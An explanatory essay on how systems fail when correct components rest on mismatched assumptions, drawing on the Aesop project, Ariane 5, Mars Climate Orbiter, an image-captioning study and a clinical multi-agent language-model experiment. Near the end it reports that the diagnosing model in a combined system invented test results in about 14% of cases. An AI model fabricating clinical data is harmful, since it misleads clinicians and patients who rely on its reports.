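# How Systems Fail When Every Component Works: Mismatched Assumptions Between Suppliers and Integrators, and What AI Components Change

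## How correct parts can make a faulty system

An interface mismatch is a difference between what one part of a system assumes and what another part provides. It can make a system fail even when every part works as its maker promised. Engineers have traced the loss of spacecraft to such mismatches, and similar faults are now a concern in hospital software and in products that contain AI models. A common claim is that AI models make these faults more likely and harder to find, because the people who build with the models cannot see how they work. The terms for judging that claim come from software engineering, and most of them are older than these products.

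A component is a part with its own maker, tests and interface, such as a software library, a sensor unit or a trained model. A supplier makes a component and provides it to others. An integrator builds a larger system out of components, including ones made by others. One firm can be both: a company that buys a speech recogniser and builds it into a dictation product is an integrator, and it is also a supplier to the clinic that buys the product.

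A specification states what a component must do, and for which inputs and conditions. When engineers call a component correct, or even perfect, they mean here only that it meets its specification and passes its tests. The specification itself may have asked for the wrong thing. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) retells a case in which a computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant process variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers understood software values such as a valve's setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, the valve stayed where it was and the reactor overheated.

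A component's interface is everything about it that another part can come to rely on, documented or not. Shaw gives a recent example from Lewis Binns, whose software measures silicon wafers in a chip factory. The software collected some data purely for internal use. When the manufacturing process changed, Binns changed the data to match, and downstream users complained because they had come to rely on it even though he had never published it. Even fixing a bug can break another component whose developers had found the bug and worked around it.

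### A heater and a missing reading

A heating system might have three temperature sensors, a routine that averages their readings, and a controller that switches the heater on when the average falls below 18 degrees. A sensor that cannot get a reading reports -1, and the averaging routine accepts any number. Suppose two sensors report 20 and 22 while the third loses contact with its probe and reports -1. The average is (20 + 22 - 1) / 3, or 13.7 degrees, so the heater comes on even though the room is at about 21 degrees.

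Every part passed its tests. The sensor's maker had unplugged the probe and confirmed that the unit reported -1. The averaging routine's programmer had checked its arithmetic on lists of numbers, including negative ones. The controller's maker had confirmed that 13.7 degrees turns the heater on. Every part would pass the same tests again after the incident, because no test covered the convention that -1 means there is no temperature reading.

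Those were component tests, which examine one part alone under conditions its maker chose. An integration test runs the joined parts under the conditions in which the system will work. It would have caught this fault only if somebody had unplugged a sensor during the test, because the system works correctly with three healthy sensors. The fault is harder to notice in a larger system. With ten sensors, nine of them at 21 and one at -1, the average is 18.8 degrees. That figure is wrong by more than two degrees, but the heater stays off, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

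### Promises that hold only under conditions

Engineers use a contract to describe what went wrong. A contract is a pair (A, G) attached to a component. The assumption A is a condition that the component's surroundings must meet for it to work as promised. The guarantee G is the behavior promised when A holds. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, compare a contract to the information in a datasheet, which lists the voltages an electronic part tolerates and what it will deliver at those voltages. The contracts of several parts can also be combined using an algebra, but the heater example requires only the basic idea.

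Suppose the averaging routine assumes that every number it receives is a measured temperature, and guarantees that its output is the average of those temperatures. The -1 breaks the assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies. In logical notation, a correct component with assumption A and guarantee G satisfies A ⇒ G ("if A, then G"), which is true whenever A is false. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines a state as satisfying the contract if it lies outside the assumption or if the guarantee holds in it. A component can therefore satisfy its contract and still produce useless output.

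Tests run inside A provide evidence about the component's behaviour only inside A. The supplier can't solve this by testing more before delivery. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that nobody can establish that a component's assumptions about its environment hold until that environment is fixed. They propose adding a monitor that checks the environment after deployment and raises an alarm when the environment violates an assumption. In the heating system, the monitor could be a few lines of code in front of the averaging routine, provided someone had written the assumption down.

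One can also write the contract so that the routine assumes only that it receives numbers and guarantees only their arithmetic mean. The routine then met its guarantee, and the broken assumption is in the controller, which requires a room temperature but received something else. A contract therefore shows where one component's guarantee falls short of what another requires, but it does not settle whose mistake the fault was.

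The same gap appears in the theory of testing. Testers often judge a set of tests by a coverage standard, such as whether it runs every statement of the code at least once. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, proves that a set of tests can be adequate for a component alone but inadequate for the same component inside a particular program. For example, a supplier's tests can reach every statement using inputs that the program never sends. Tests can also be adequate for a component inside a program but not for the component alone, because an integrator who uses a small part of a component needs to test only that part. But the integrator, who knows which inputs matter, may lack access to the code and tests. Rosenblum notes that when different and possibly competing suppliers make the parts, none of them has access to everything the tests would require.

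His theorems show that the gap can exist, but not how often it does. His stricter standard might not have prevented the heater failure. The averaging routine has no separate statement for missing readings, so a test with three ordinary temperatures, which the program certainly sends, runs every statement. This kind of coverage measures only the code that was written, so it would not reveal that a line was missing.

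### Aesop and architectural mismatch

Software engineers call a large class of these faults architectural mismatch, a term that comes from a project that went badly. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe how their group at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build Aesop, a program for generating design tools. A user would describe an architectural style (a way of arranging the large parts of a program, such as a chain of filters), and Aesop would produce an environment for designing systems in that style, with a graphical editor, a database of designs and tools for analysing them.

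Few of the system's underlying functions were new, so the team decided to reuse existing software for them. They picked OBST, a public-domain database; InterViews, a Stanford University toolkit for building graphical interfaces; SoftBench, a Hewlett-Packard system that lets tools broadcast events to one another; and the Mach RPC Interface Generator, or MIG, which produces the code that lets one program call a procedure in another. They chose with some care, and all four packages were written in C or C++, came with source code, suited the team's machines and had been used in several earlier projects. The team estimated that the work would take six months and one person-year of effort.

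The prototype took two years and nearly five person-years to build, and it was still huge, slow and hard to maintain. At first, saving a simple diagram of about 20 objects took several minutes. Starting a minimal environment took about three minutes.

One of the worst conflicts concerned the event loop, the part of a program that waits for something to happen (a mouse click, a message from another program) and then calls the routine that handles it. The event loop therefore controls what runs when. SoftBench, InterViews and MIG each had its own loop, and no two were compatible. Since the loops had to run inside the same process, the team could not put a relay between them. They worked out from the source code how the InterViews loop operated and rewrote it to check regularly for SoftBench events. They never found time to do the same for MIG, and gave up a feature they had considered important.

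Garlan and colleagues sorted the clashing assumptions into four classes. The event loops belong to the class about the nature of the components, which also covers the supporting software that a package includes or requires. SoftBench was built on the assumption that every tool had a graphical interface, so even a compiler without a window had to include a graphics library. Another class covers the connectors, the channels through which components communicate. SoftBench passed text strings, Mach's procedure calls passed C data, and Aesop's tools worked mainly with pointers to database and C++ objects. Every call to the database therefore had to be translated, and this translation became the system's most serious bottleneck.

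OBST caused the problem with global structure. Its locking scheme was built on the assumption that tools communicate only with the database and never with each other, so it treated two tools working on the same data as in conflict. But Aesop's tools delegated work to each other. Under OBST's scheme, cooperating tools would either block one another permanently or leave the data inconsistent, so the team had to write its own transaction manager on top. The remaining class concerns the construction process. Several packages were designed to have their own generated code tie the rest of the application together. With more than one such package, the team had to feed one generator's output into the next, in the right order, at every rebuild.

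The team attributed virtually all of its problems to conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down, not to the makers of the packages. The packages had seemed to run well in its first tests, and the team was using them for their advertised purposes. This is the team's own account of one project, and it acknowledges that its members might simply have been poor system builders. They discounted that explanation mainly because others had met similar trouble, which is weak evidence. Still, three incompatible event loops in one process would conflict however skilled the builders were, and better programmers would only have fixed the problem sooner.

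Aesop's mismatches were mostly conspicuous, because the parts did not work together or worked so slowly that everybody noticed. The heater's mismatch is easier to miss, because it produces a plausible number and no part reports an error.

By 2009 reuse was ordinary. *Architectural Mismatch: Why Reuse Is Still So Hard*, a follow-up by Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009), estimates that developers reused thousands of lines of other people's code for every line they wrote. Some of the old problems had shrunk. Standard frameworks narrowed the range of parts that builders might try to combine, and shared environments such as the web browser hid many differences between machines. Builders who made an early working prototype could see a mismatch sooner, though they could not learn its cause from the prototype. Documentation had improved less. Few people used the languages available for recording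 a component's assumptions, and the common ones gave little support for detecting mismatches automatically. Builders mostly repaired mismatches by wrapping components in adapter code, which for an old stand-alone program could be close to a complete rewrite.

Garlan and colleagues also listed difficulties that their first article had not considered. In 1995 they had treated mismatch as a problem that arises during development, before anyone uses the system. Newer systems swapped parts while running and evolved over years as components and standards changed, so parts that fitted at the start could stop fitting. Components also had to deal with others that might be malicious. A firm whose system had come to depend on one provider's platform might find that moving it cost nearly as much as building it had.

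### Broken parts and unreliable parts

An assembled system can also fail because a part violates its own specification, which is a defect rather than a mismatch. If a sensor specified as accurate to half a degree reads 35 degrees in a 20-degree room, it is defective, and its maker can reproduce the error on a workbench without the heater. After the -1 incident, by contrast, the sensor's maker would find nothing to repair, because the sensor had met its specification.

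Systems also fail because small chances of failure accumulate across their parts. If a system needs four parts, each works 90% of the time, and they fail independently, then all four work together about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). These failures come from chance rather than misunderstanding, and the remedies are better parts or spare ones. With two copies of each part, where one working copy is enough, each pair works 99% of the time and the whole system about 96%. Spares would not fix the heater, because a second averaging routine would receive the same three numbers and also return 13.7. Their agreement might even reassure someone that the result was right.

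Safety researchers have had to argue for this distinction. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential theory of accidents that concentrated on failures combining in unexpected ways. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that accidents can also happen when components that have not failed interact unsafely. They rate redundancy among the least effective ways of designing for safety, partly because each extra part can interact with the rest. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, causing the core to partly melt.

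The kinds of failure can overlap in a real incident. The heater's trouble began with ordinary unreliability, when a probe lost contact, and the sensor handled this exactly as specified. With a more reliable probe, the wrong average would occur less often, but the fault would also be harder to find, because the faulty convention would remain and testers would have fewer chances to notice it.

### Black boxes

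The user of a black-box component can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot inspect how it works. Much ordinary software is supplied this way, as compiled code or as a network service, and that need not be a problem. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines a component as an interface, an expected behaviour described by contracts and, optionally, an implementation. A buyer with a complete contract could use the component without seeing its implementation. The Aesop team, by contrast, had no statement of the packages' assumptions, but it had the source code, so it could read and rewrite an event loop when it had to.

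The buyer of a trained model usually has neither. The model's behaviour comes from numerical parameters, called weights, which an automatic procedure has adjusted using a large collection of examples. Many suppliers keep the weights and examples to themselves and sell access to the outputs. Some publish the weights, but a large model has billions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "ignore -1". Anyone who reads the averaging routine can see that it has no case for a missing reading. With a trained model, the integrator has to think of testing a missing reading, then hope that the result holds in slightly different circumstances. This opacity also affects the rest of the system. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) makes the general architectural argument that AI systems inherit the structural limitations of the models they are built around.

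Suppliers can seldom offer a full contract for a model, because people tend to train models for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. Shaw adds that because these models are statistical, any assurance about their results can only be a statement of probability. For example, a supplier might report that a model was right on 95% of its test examples. This is a limited guarantee, and it assumes that the buyer's inputs resemble those examples. The buyer can hardly check that without seeing the examples.

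## Two spacecraft lost at an interface: Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter

Ordinary software, whose rules programmers write line by line, can also depend on new inputs resembling the old ones. The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Its navigation units ran software from Ariane 4, and on the new rocket's flight path that software produced a number too large for the space reserved for it. NASA lost contact with its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 as the spacecraft arrived at Mars. One program had written thruster data in pound-seconds, and another had read it as newton-seconds. Unlike the Mars software, the Ariane software had met its specification.

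### From an overflow to a lost rocket

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) is the fullest public account of the Ariane failure. Searchers recovered both navigation units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the data stored in the units' memories. Simulations using the actual flight's trajectory then reproduced the whole chain of events, so there is little doubt about the technical sequence.

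Each unit, called an inertial reference system, used gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to calculate which way the rocket was pointing and how fast it was moving. It sent the results to the main on-board computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran as a standby, so the main computer could switch to it immediately if the active unit failed.

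One routine in the software aligned the unit before launch by finding the directions of gravity and north while the rocket stood still. The routine also calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses, to indicate how precise the alignment was. The software converted this quantity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format with a much smaller range, whose largest possible value is 32,767.

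The alignment routine had no purpose after lift-off, but it was still running. Ariane 5 accelerated hard at the start and gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so horizontal bias rose far higher than it ever had before. The rocket then failed in under three seconds, counted here from the command to ignite the main engine:

1. At 36.7 seconds the standby unit tried to convert a value above the limit. This raised an exception (an error signal inside the program), and the unit shut its processor down.
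2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which was running the same software on the same motion, did the same.
3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic bit pattern as it failed. The main computer had no working unit to switch to, and it processed the pattern as flight data.
4. On the basis of that data the main computer swung the nozzles of the boosters, and then of the main engine, to their extreme positions, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
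5. The rocket turned until it was meeting the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. At about 39 seconds the air loads tore the boosters away from the main stage, and this triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended.

The third step repeats the heater's fault, in which a code meaning "no reading" was treated as a reading. Recognising the code would have helped less here, because the main computer would still have lacked attitude data. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped.

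### Why the conversion had no protection

A few extra instructions could have caught the oversized number, and the engineers had considered adding them. They aimed to use at most 80% of the unit's computing capacity, so they did not want to protect every conversion. They examined each operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

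That conclusion was true for horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it, and the source code contained no reference to a justification. The assumption was somewhere in the project's many documents, where an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice it.

The routine was still running in flight because Ariane 5 had inherited a feature that let controllers restart a halted countdown quickly. On Ariane 4 the units entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown. If controllers halted the countdown in the next few seconds, a fresh alignment would take 45 minutes or more and could make them miss a short launch window. The designers therefore let the alignment routine continue for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to regain full control. Controllers used the feature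 once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the engineers kept it for commonality, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked. On the new rocket the routine ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

### Two levels of testing that relied on each other

The supplier tested the units rigorously, in physical conditions harsher than Ariane 5 would produce, but nobody tested them with the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' requirements and specification, so the supplier had no trajectory requirement to test against. Engineers cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration on the ground, but they could have fed the units simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that such a test would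 have exposed the fault.

A second opportunity came at the facility where the project ran closed-loop simulations of complete flights, in which the main computer's commands changed the simulated flight and so changed the next sensor readings. The simulations used much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the two navigation units. The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them simulated signals, but it dropped that plan in 1992 for several reasons. The units were already considered fully qualified from their equipment tests. The facility could not generate signals precise enough to test the navigation software properly, and only a model could imitate the failures that the engineers wanted to study. The units also worked in steps of one millisecond and the facility in steps of six, which complicated the electronics between them.

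The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong because a system test should also verify that the whole system works for its particular application. It would have preferred a less precise simulation that included the real units. The system tests omitted the units on the grounds that the equipment tests had covered them, but the equipment tests had not included the trajectory.

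### Two copies of one assumption

The standby unit could not help because it ran the same software as the active unit and measured the same motion. A spare protects against independent failures, such as random hardware faults, but an input that stops one unit through a software error will almost certainly stop another running the same software.

The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing its details and stopping. This rule made sense only for hardware faults, when the computer can no longer be trusted and a healthy one is standing by. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. On this flight, it caused two healthy units to shut down over an error in the alignment routine, which neither needed. The board recommended switching that routine off at lift-off and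 never again allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data.

It also described the unprotected conversion as a design error. Ariane is still a case of correct parts failing together, in the limited sense that the unit met its specification. The board acknowledged that the supplier had only followed the specification in stopping the processor. The specification also contained no Ariane 5 trajectory, so the unit did not violate it by failing on one.

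### Would a written contract have saved the rocket?

A dispute over the lesson began seven months after the launch. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the failure a "reuse specification error", meaning that the project had reused a module without a precise specification. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language in which programmers write a routine's contract into its code. In Eiffel, the conversion routine could have included a precondition, which every caller must satisfy, stating that horizontal bias may not exceed a given maximum.

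They thought this would "probably" have prevented the loss, and considered three ways it might have. A violated precondition can raise an alarm during testing. It can also raise one in flight, though they expected that the project would have switched the checks off to save computing time. They relied mainly on the third way, arguing that any competent quality-assurance team would have compared every call with its precondition and seen immediately that Ariane 5 did not satisfy this one.

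Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, found too little evidence even for "probably". He developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, and he pointed out that the third way needed several things to go right. The programmers would have had to write the precondition, although they believed that the value could never get so high. They would also have had to write it correctly, which Jézéquel and Meyer had not done. Their sample routine converts one integer to another, but the real fault arose in converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the rocket's software would have failed before reaching the check. The routine also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would cause the same failure. Reviewers would then have had to pick this precondition out of many and know how large horizontal bias would become on Ariane 5. The supplier's reviewers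 did not have the trajectory. The prime contractor's reviewers did, but they might have been the people who had agreed to leave it out.

He was just as critical of the other two ways. A check during testing detects the problem only if the test includes the Ariane 5 trajectory, and no test of the units did. Turning the checks off for flight also means flying a slightly different program from the one tested. If the checks stay on in flight, a violated precondition raises an exception, and in these units every exception led to a shutdown.

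Some of these points are minor. A slip in a two-page article's example is weak evidence against the method, and the missing lower limit would not have mattered on a flight where the number was too large. The point about the trajectory is much stronger, because a reviewer can judge a stated limit only with some estimate of how high the value will go, and the partners had left out the data needed to make one. They had also examined this variable and decided it was safe, so a precondition would have recorded a limit that they already believed the rocket could not reach.

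Still, the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's findings support the case for contracts more than Garlington acknowledged. The Board noted that the unit's specification did not list the restrictions on use that followed from how the supplier had built it. It said that such a list should be mandatory for critical devices and would have helped reveal the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. A list like this is close to a contract, though written in a document rather than in Eiffel. Jézéquel moved to a similar position in his reply to Garlington, which he posted with comments by Robert Dewar and other programmers. He conceded that writing contracts was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to prevent the loss, and said the necessary step was to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting. Dewar, a strong advocate of the rival language Ada, thought that almost any extra care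 in this area would have avoided the crash, and found the claim for Eiffel unconvincing.

Garlington's own remedy was the integrated test, which needed no new language and no change to the code. It also depended on somebody having doubts, because the project had planned such a test and then cancelled it. But a test doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which of seven variables matters. The evidence for it is also better, because simulations after the accident showed that the unit's software fails when it runs on the real trajectory, whereas nobody can rerun the reviews with a precondition in the code. A written limit might have saved the rocket, but the evidence doesn't show that it probably would have.

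### Mars Climate Orbiter and the missing conversion

Mars Climate Orbiter's builder and navigators did have a written agreement about the data passing between them. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver designed and built the spacecraft, and a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. It was to be the first interplanetary weather satellite and a radio relay for a lander. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put its cost at $125 million.

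The spacecraft kept its orientation with spinning wheels, and from time to time it fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that the wheels had built up. Every firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (its force multiplied by its duration) and wrote the result to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface document required newton-seconds and the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. A firing of 10 pound-seconds therefore has an impulse of 44.5 newton-seconds, but the file contained the number 10 and the navigation software treated it as 10 newton-seconds. It underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. (A later case study, NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), describes the figures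 as increased by that factor, which gets the direction wrong.)

Each error was small, but there were many because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The orbiter's single solar panel made it lopsided, so sunlight pushing on it built up momentum quickly. Its engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over once a day to cancel the effect, but later decided this was unnecessary and did not tell the navigators.

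The mistake could have been found during the nine-month journey. For the first four months, formatting faults made the files unusable, so the navigators worked from e-mails announcing each thruster firing. They began using the files in April 1999, once the formatting was fixed, and within a week the figures were clearly too low. The cause was hard to find from Earth because the navigators measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line.

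On 15 September a course correction aimed the orbiter at a point 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the following week the navigators' estimate of that altitude fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive down to about 80. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but had not prepared one, and went ahead with the planned engine burn. The signal vanished 49 seconds earlier than predicted. After correcting the units, the navigators calculated that the orbiter had come within 57 kilometres of the surface.

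Strictly speaking, the ground program was a defective part because it violated a written specification, but its fault was also an interface mismatch. Nothing in the navigation software exposed the fault, because a 10 with no unit attached looks equally reasonable in either unit. The specification was explicit and correct, but the programmers did not follow it, so the case counts against relying on written contracts alone. An Eiffel-style limit on the size of the number might not have helped either, since figures that are too small can still fall within the permitted range. The NASA board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program end to end, from a thruster firing to the resulting estimate of the path. Tom Gavin of JPL, quoted in NASA's later case study, said the problem was less the error itself than the failure to look at the system from end to end and find it.

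### Who knew what, and which test would have found it

On Ariane 5, the supplier knew the 16-bit limit and the prime contractor knew the trajectory, but nobody compared the limit with the highest value that an Ariane 5 flight would produce. Partners at several contractual levels had jointly agreed to leave the variable unprotected and to omit the trajectory from the specification, so the failure cannot be explained simply by one side withholding information.

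On Mars Climate Orbiter, the supplier was responsible for the units, and the navigators assumed that the file followed the interface document. But the navigators had the better evidence that something was wrong, because their own tracking data did not match the file. They raised the discrepancy informally and by e-mail but never filed it in the project's formal anomaly-reporting system. The spacecraft's onboard software used metric units correctly, and the spacecraft routinely sent its own velocity figures for each firing to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of these figures until long after launch. The NASA board judged that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem.

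An end-to-end test before launch could have run one thruster firing of known strength through the ground program and the navigation software, then compared the predicted change in velocity with the change calculated from the laws of motion. The two would have differed by a factor of 4.45. A simpler component test would also have found the error if the tester had taken the expected answer from the interface document. Lockheed Martin could have run that test alone, but the supplier of the Ariane units could not have run an equivalent one, because the test required a trajectory that the supplier's specification did not contain.

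## An image-captioning system that could get worse when a part got better

Investigators could compare the Ariane and Mars software with written specifications, but engineers who combine trained models usually have no comparable documents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied what this means for repairs. It measured how photograph captions written by a system of three trained models changed when people corrected the output of one model at a time. Some corrections helped a great deal, some did almost nothing, and a few made a caption worse.

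### Simulated repairs

The system dated from 2015 and worked in three steps:

1. A visual detector listed words for what the photograph showed, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its vocabulary was 1,000 words.
2. A language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, turned the list into the 500 likeliest captions. It had no access to the photograph.
3. A reranker compared these captions with the photograph and selected the best match.

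Engineers had trained each model separately, on the same public collection of 160,000 images with five human-written captions each.

An engineer would normally have to build a better detector to learn whether it would improve the captions. Nushi and colleagues instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to correct the components' output. For the detector, three workers per image added missing objects and activities to the word list and removed wrong ones. For the language model, workers marked captions that were not fluent or made no sense, without seeing the photograph, because the language model had no access to it either. For the reranker, five workers saw the photograph with its ten best captions and picked up to three. The researchers put the majority's corrections back into the system and ran the remaining steps again.

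Another five workers rated each final caption for 1,000 images. They scored its accuracy, detail, language and common sense, and gave it a general rating from 1 to 5. The researchers left the general rating unexplained to avoid suggesting, for example, that accuracy mattered more than detail. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
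|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers expected improvements to the detector to help most, but corrections to the reranker helped more. Corrections to the language model helped little because most captions with language errors had other faults too.

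Correcting the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 percentage points, or seven images in a thousand. A difference that small could be chance, but five automatic scores, which compare captions with human-written ones, also fell slightly, and correcting both activities and objects gave a worse result than correcting objects alone. Better activity words did not help and may have done slight harm.

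### A blender and a teddy bear

Nushi and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean that several components contribute to a fault and nobody can separate their shares. The system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a photograph with no blender in it. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had turned the list into an odd sentence, which it ranked 108th of its 500 candidates. The reranker then selected that sentence despite its low-scoring word. Better output from any of the three might have prevented the caption.

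Non-monotonic error means that improving a part can make the whole system worse. Another photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, and the detector's word list wrongly included "computer". The caption described a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. When the researchers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard, though there was no person in the photograph. The error in the list had hidden a weakness in the language model, which rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable and so added a person to wear them.

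The researchers had access to the whole system, and some of its builders helped them understand and modify it, so supplier secrecy did not contribute to these difficulties. Integrators who buy a model and see only its outputs have the same problem with less information.

### Tax software and the missing specification

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, trace both problems to a lack of specifications. They compare the captioning system with tax software in which one part calculates taxable income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each part's output is either right or wrong for the input it received, so if the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income part. Nobody can write a similar rule for deciding whether a caption is right for its image. People may disagree about whether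 a caption is good, and even where they agree, nobody expects a model to be right every time. Kästner and colleagues note that for some hard tasks, engineers would be happy with 30% accuracy.

Repairing one part of the tax software can temporarily make its results less correct, so Kästner and colleagues go slightly too far when they also claim that this should never happen. Suppose the income part reports 1,000 dollars too much and a separate bug makes the deductions part subtract 1,000 dollars too much. The errors cancel, so the taxable income is right until somebody repairs only the income part. Kästner and colleagues allow that a repair can expose another bug in this way, but their point is that the bug was already there. The engineer can use the specification to find what to repair next, and once every part is right, the return is right. There is no such assurance for the captioning system,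 where 13% of captions were still unsatisfactory with corrections to all three components.

Kästner and colleagues concede that ordinary software almost never has the formal specifications found in textbooks, which weakens the contrast. Most specifications are informal, such as a software library's documentation, and many requirements remain unwritten. They answer that engineers can still provide a specification on demand when something goes wrong, and use it to assign blame or renegotiate with whoever uses the part.

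This answer works for tax rules because the law already defines the right figure. It works less well for the earlier cases, where writing down a rule after a failure can be a negotiation over who pays for the failure. In the heating system, an engineer could write the specification after the fault to put the blame on either the averaging routine or the controller. On Ariane 5, the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification, so including it would have required a new agreement between them.

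People can also say, case by case, what some outputs of a learned component should be. Three workers can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a blender. Nushi and colleagues used such votes to measure the detector, and found that only 44% of the object words on its lists belonged there, compared with 80% of the activity words. So an engineer can say that the detector was wrong about the blender, but nobody had promised that it would be right about every photograph, and its score of 0.57 already indicated doubt. An engineer can't say even this much about the language model, because nobody can say which 500 sentences are the correct output for a handful of words.

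The argument therefore holds, but more narrowly than the tax example suggests. Few programs of either kind have written specifications. People can state a rule that covers every input to the tax program, but they can mostly judge captions only one at a time. That makes blame uncertain, though an engineer can still find out which repairs help, as in the captioning experiment.

Kästner and colleagues see a precedent for this problem in two add-ons for the blogging program WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works correctly on an untouched blog post, but if the smiley add-on runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. Engineers manage such conflicts by testing the assembled system, keeping parts away from each other's data, and deciding in advance how to resolve disagreements. For example, a self-driving car whose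 components suggest different speeds can always use the lowest. None of these measures requires a full specification of a model.

### Why a test score does not carry over

Suppliers of learned components usually give one figure, the accuracy on a test set. Suppose a model that classifies images is right on 96% of clear images and 60% of hard ones. If the supplier's test set is 90% clear images and 10% hard ones, the model scores 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 60, or 92.4%. An integrator installs it behind another component that passes on equal numbers of clear and hard images, and the model now scores 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 60, or 78%. Errors rise from 76 to 220 per thousand images, although neither component has changed or broken and the supplier's figure was accurate for the supplier's images.

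Here the neighbouring component causes what engineers call a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. People often think of such shifts as changes in the outside world, such as a new type of camera.

An improvement in the earlier component can also lower the classifier's score. Suppose that out of 100 images, 90 of them clear, the earlier component learns to handle 80 clear ones correctly by itself. It passes on the remaining 10 clear and 10 hard images. The classifier's score drops to 78%, but the system now gets 95.6 images right on average instead of 92.4. An engineer who watched only the classifier's score would wrongly conclude that the system had got worse.

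If the supplier published the rates for clear and hard images separately, the integrator could calculate the 78% before building anything. Both would have to sort images in the same way, by the property that matters. "Clear" and "hard" are much more difficult to define for a real collection of photographs than in an example.

### Better parts in systems of language models

The captioning system's language model was simple by today's standards. Developers now build systems from large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, and assign each one a role through written instructions called a prompt. These models handle messy input far better than the 2015 components did, so improving one component might now reliably improve the whole system.

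A medical experiment by Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, suggests otherwise. It used the records of 2,400 patients, each with one of four abdominal diseases. The researchers divided diagnosis into three tasks, which were requesting examinations and tests, interpreting laboratory values, and naming the disease. Eight models first did all three tasks alone on half of the cases, apart from a few set aside for writing prompts. The researchers then combined the top scorer for each task into a "best of breed" system, in which GPT-4o requested the tests, GPT-4.1 interpreted the laboratory values, and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis.

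This system named the right disease in 67.7% of 1,190 new cases, compared with 77.4% for the best of the other multi-model systems and 75.6% for the best single model. The diagnosing model invented test results in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% in the best system. It tended to do this when GPT-4o had stopped requesting tests too early. Gemini had scored 78% in the first round using information it had gathered itself. In the combined system it received information selected by GPT-4o, which is a distribution shift of the kind just described.

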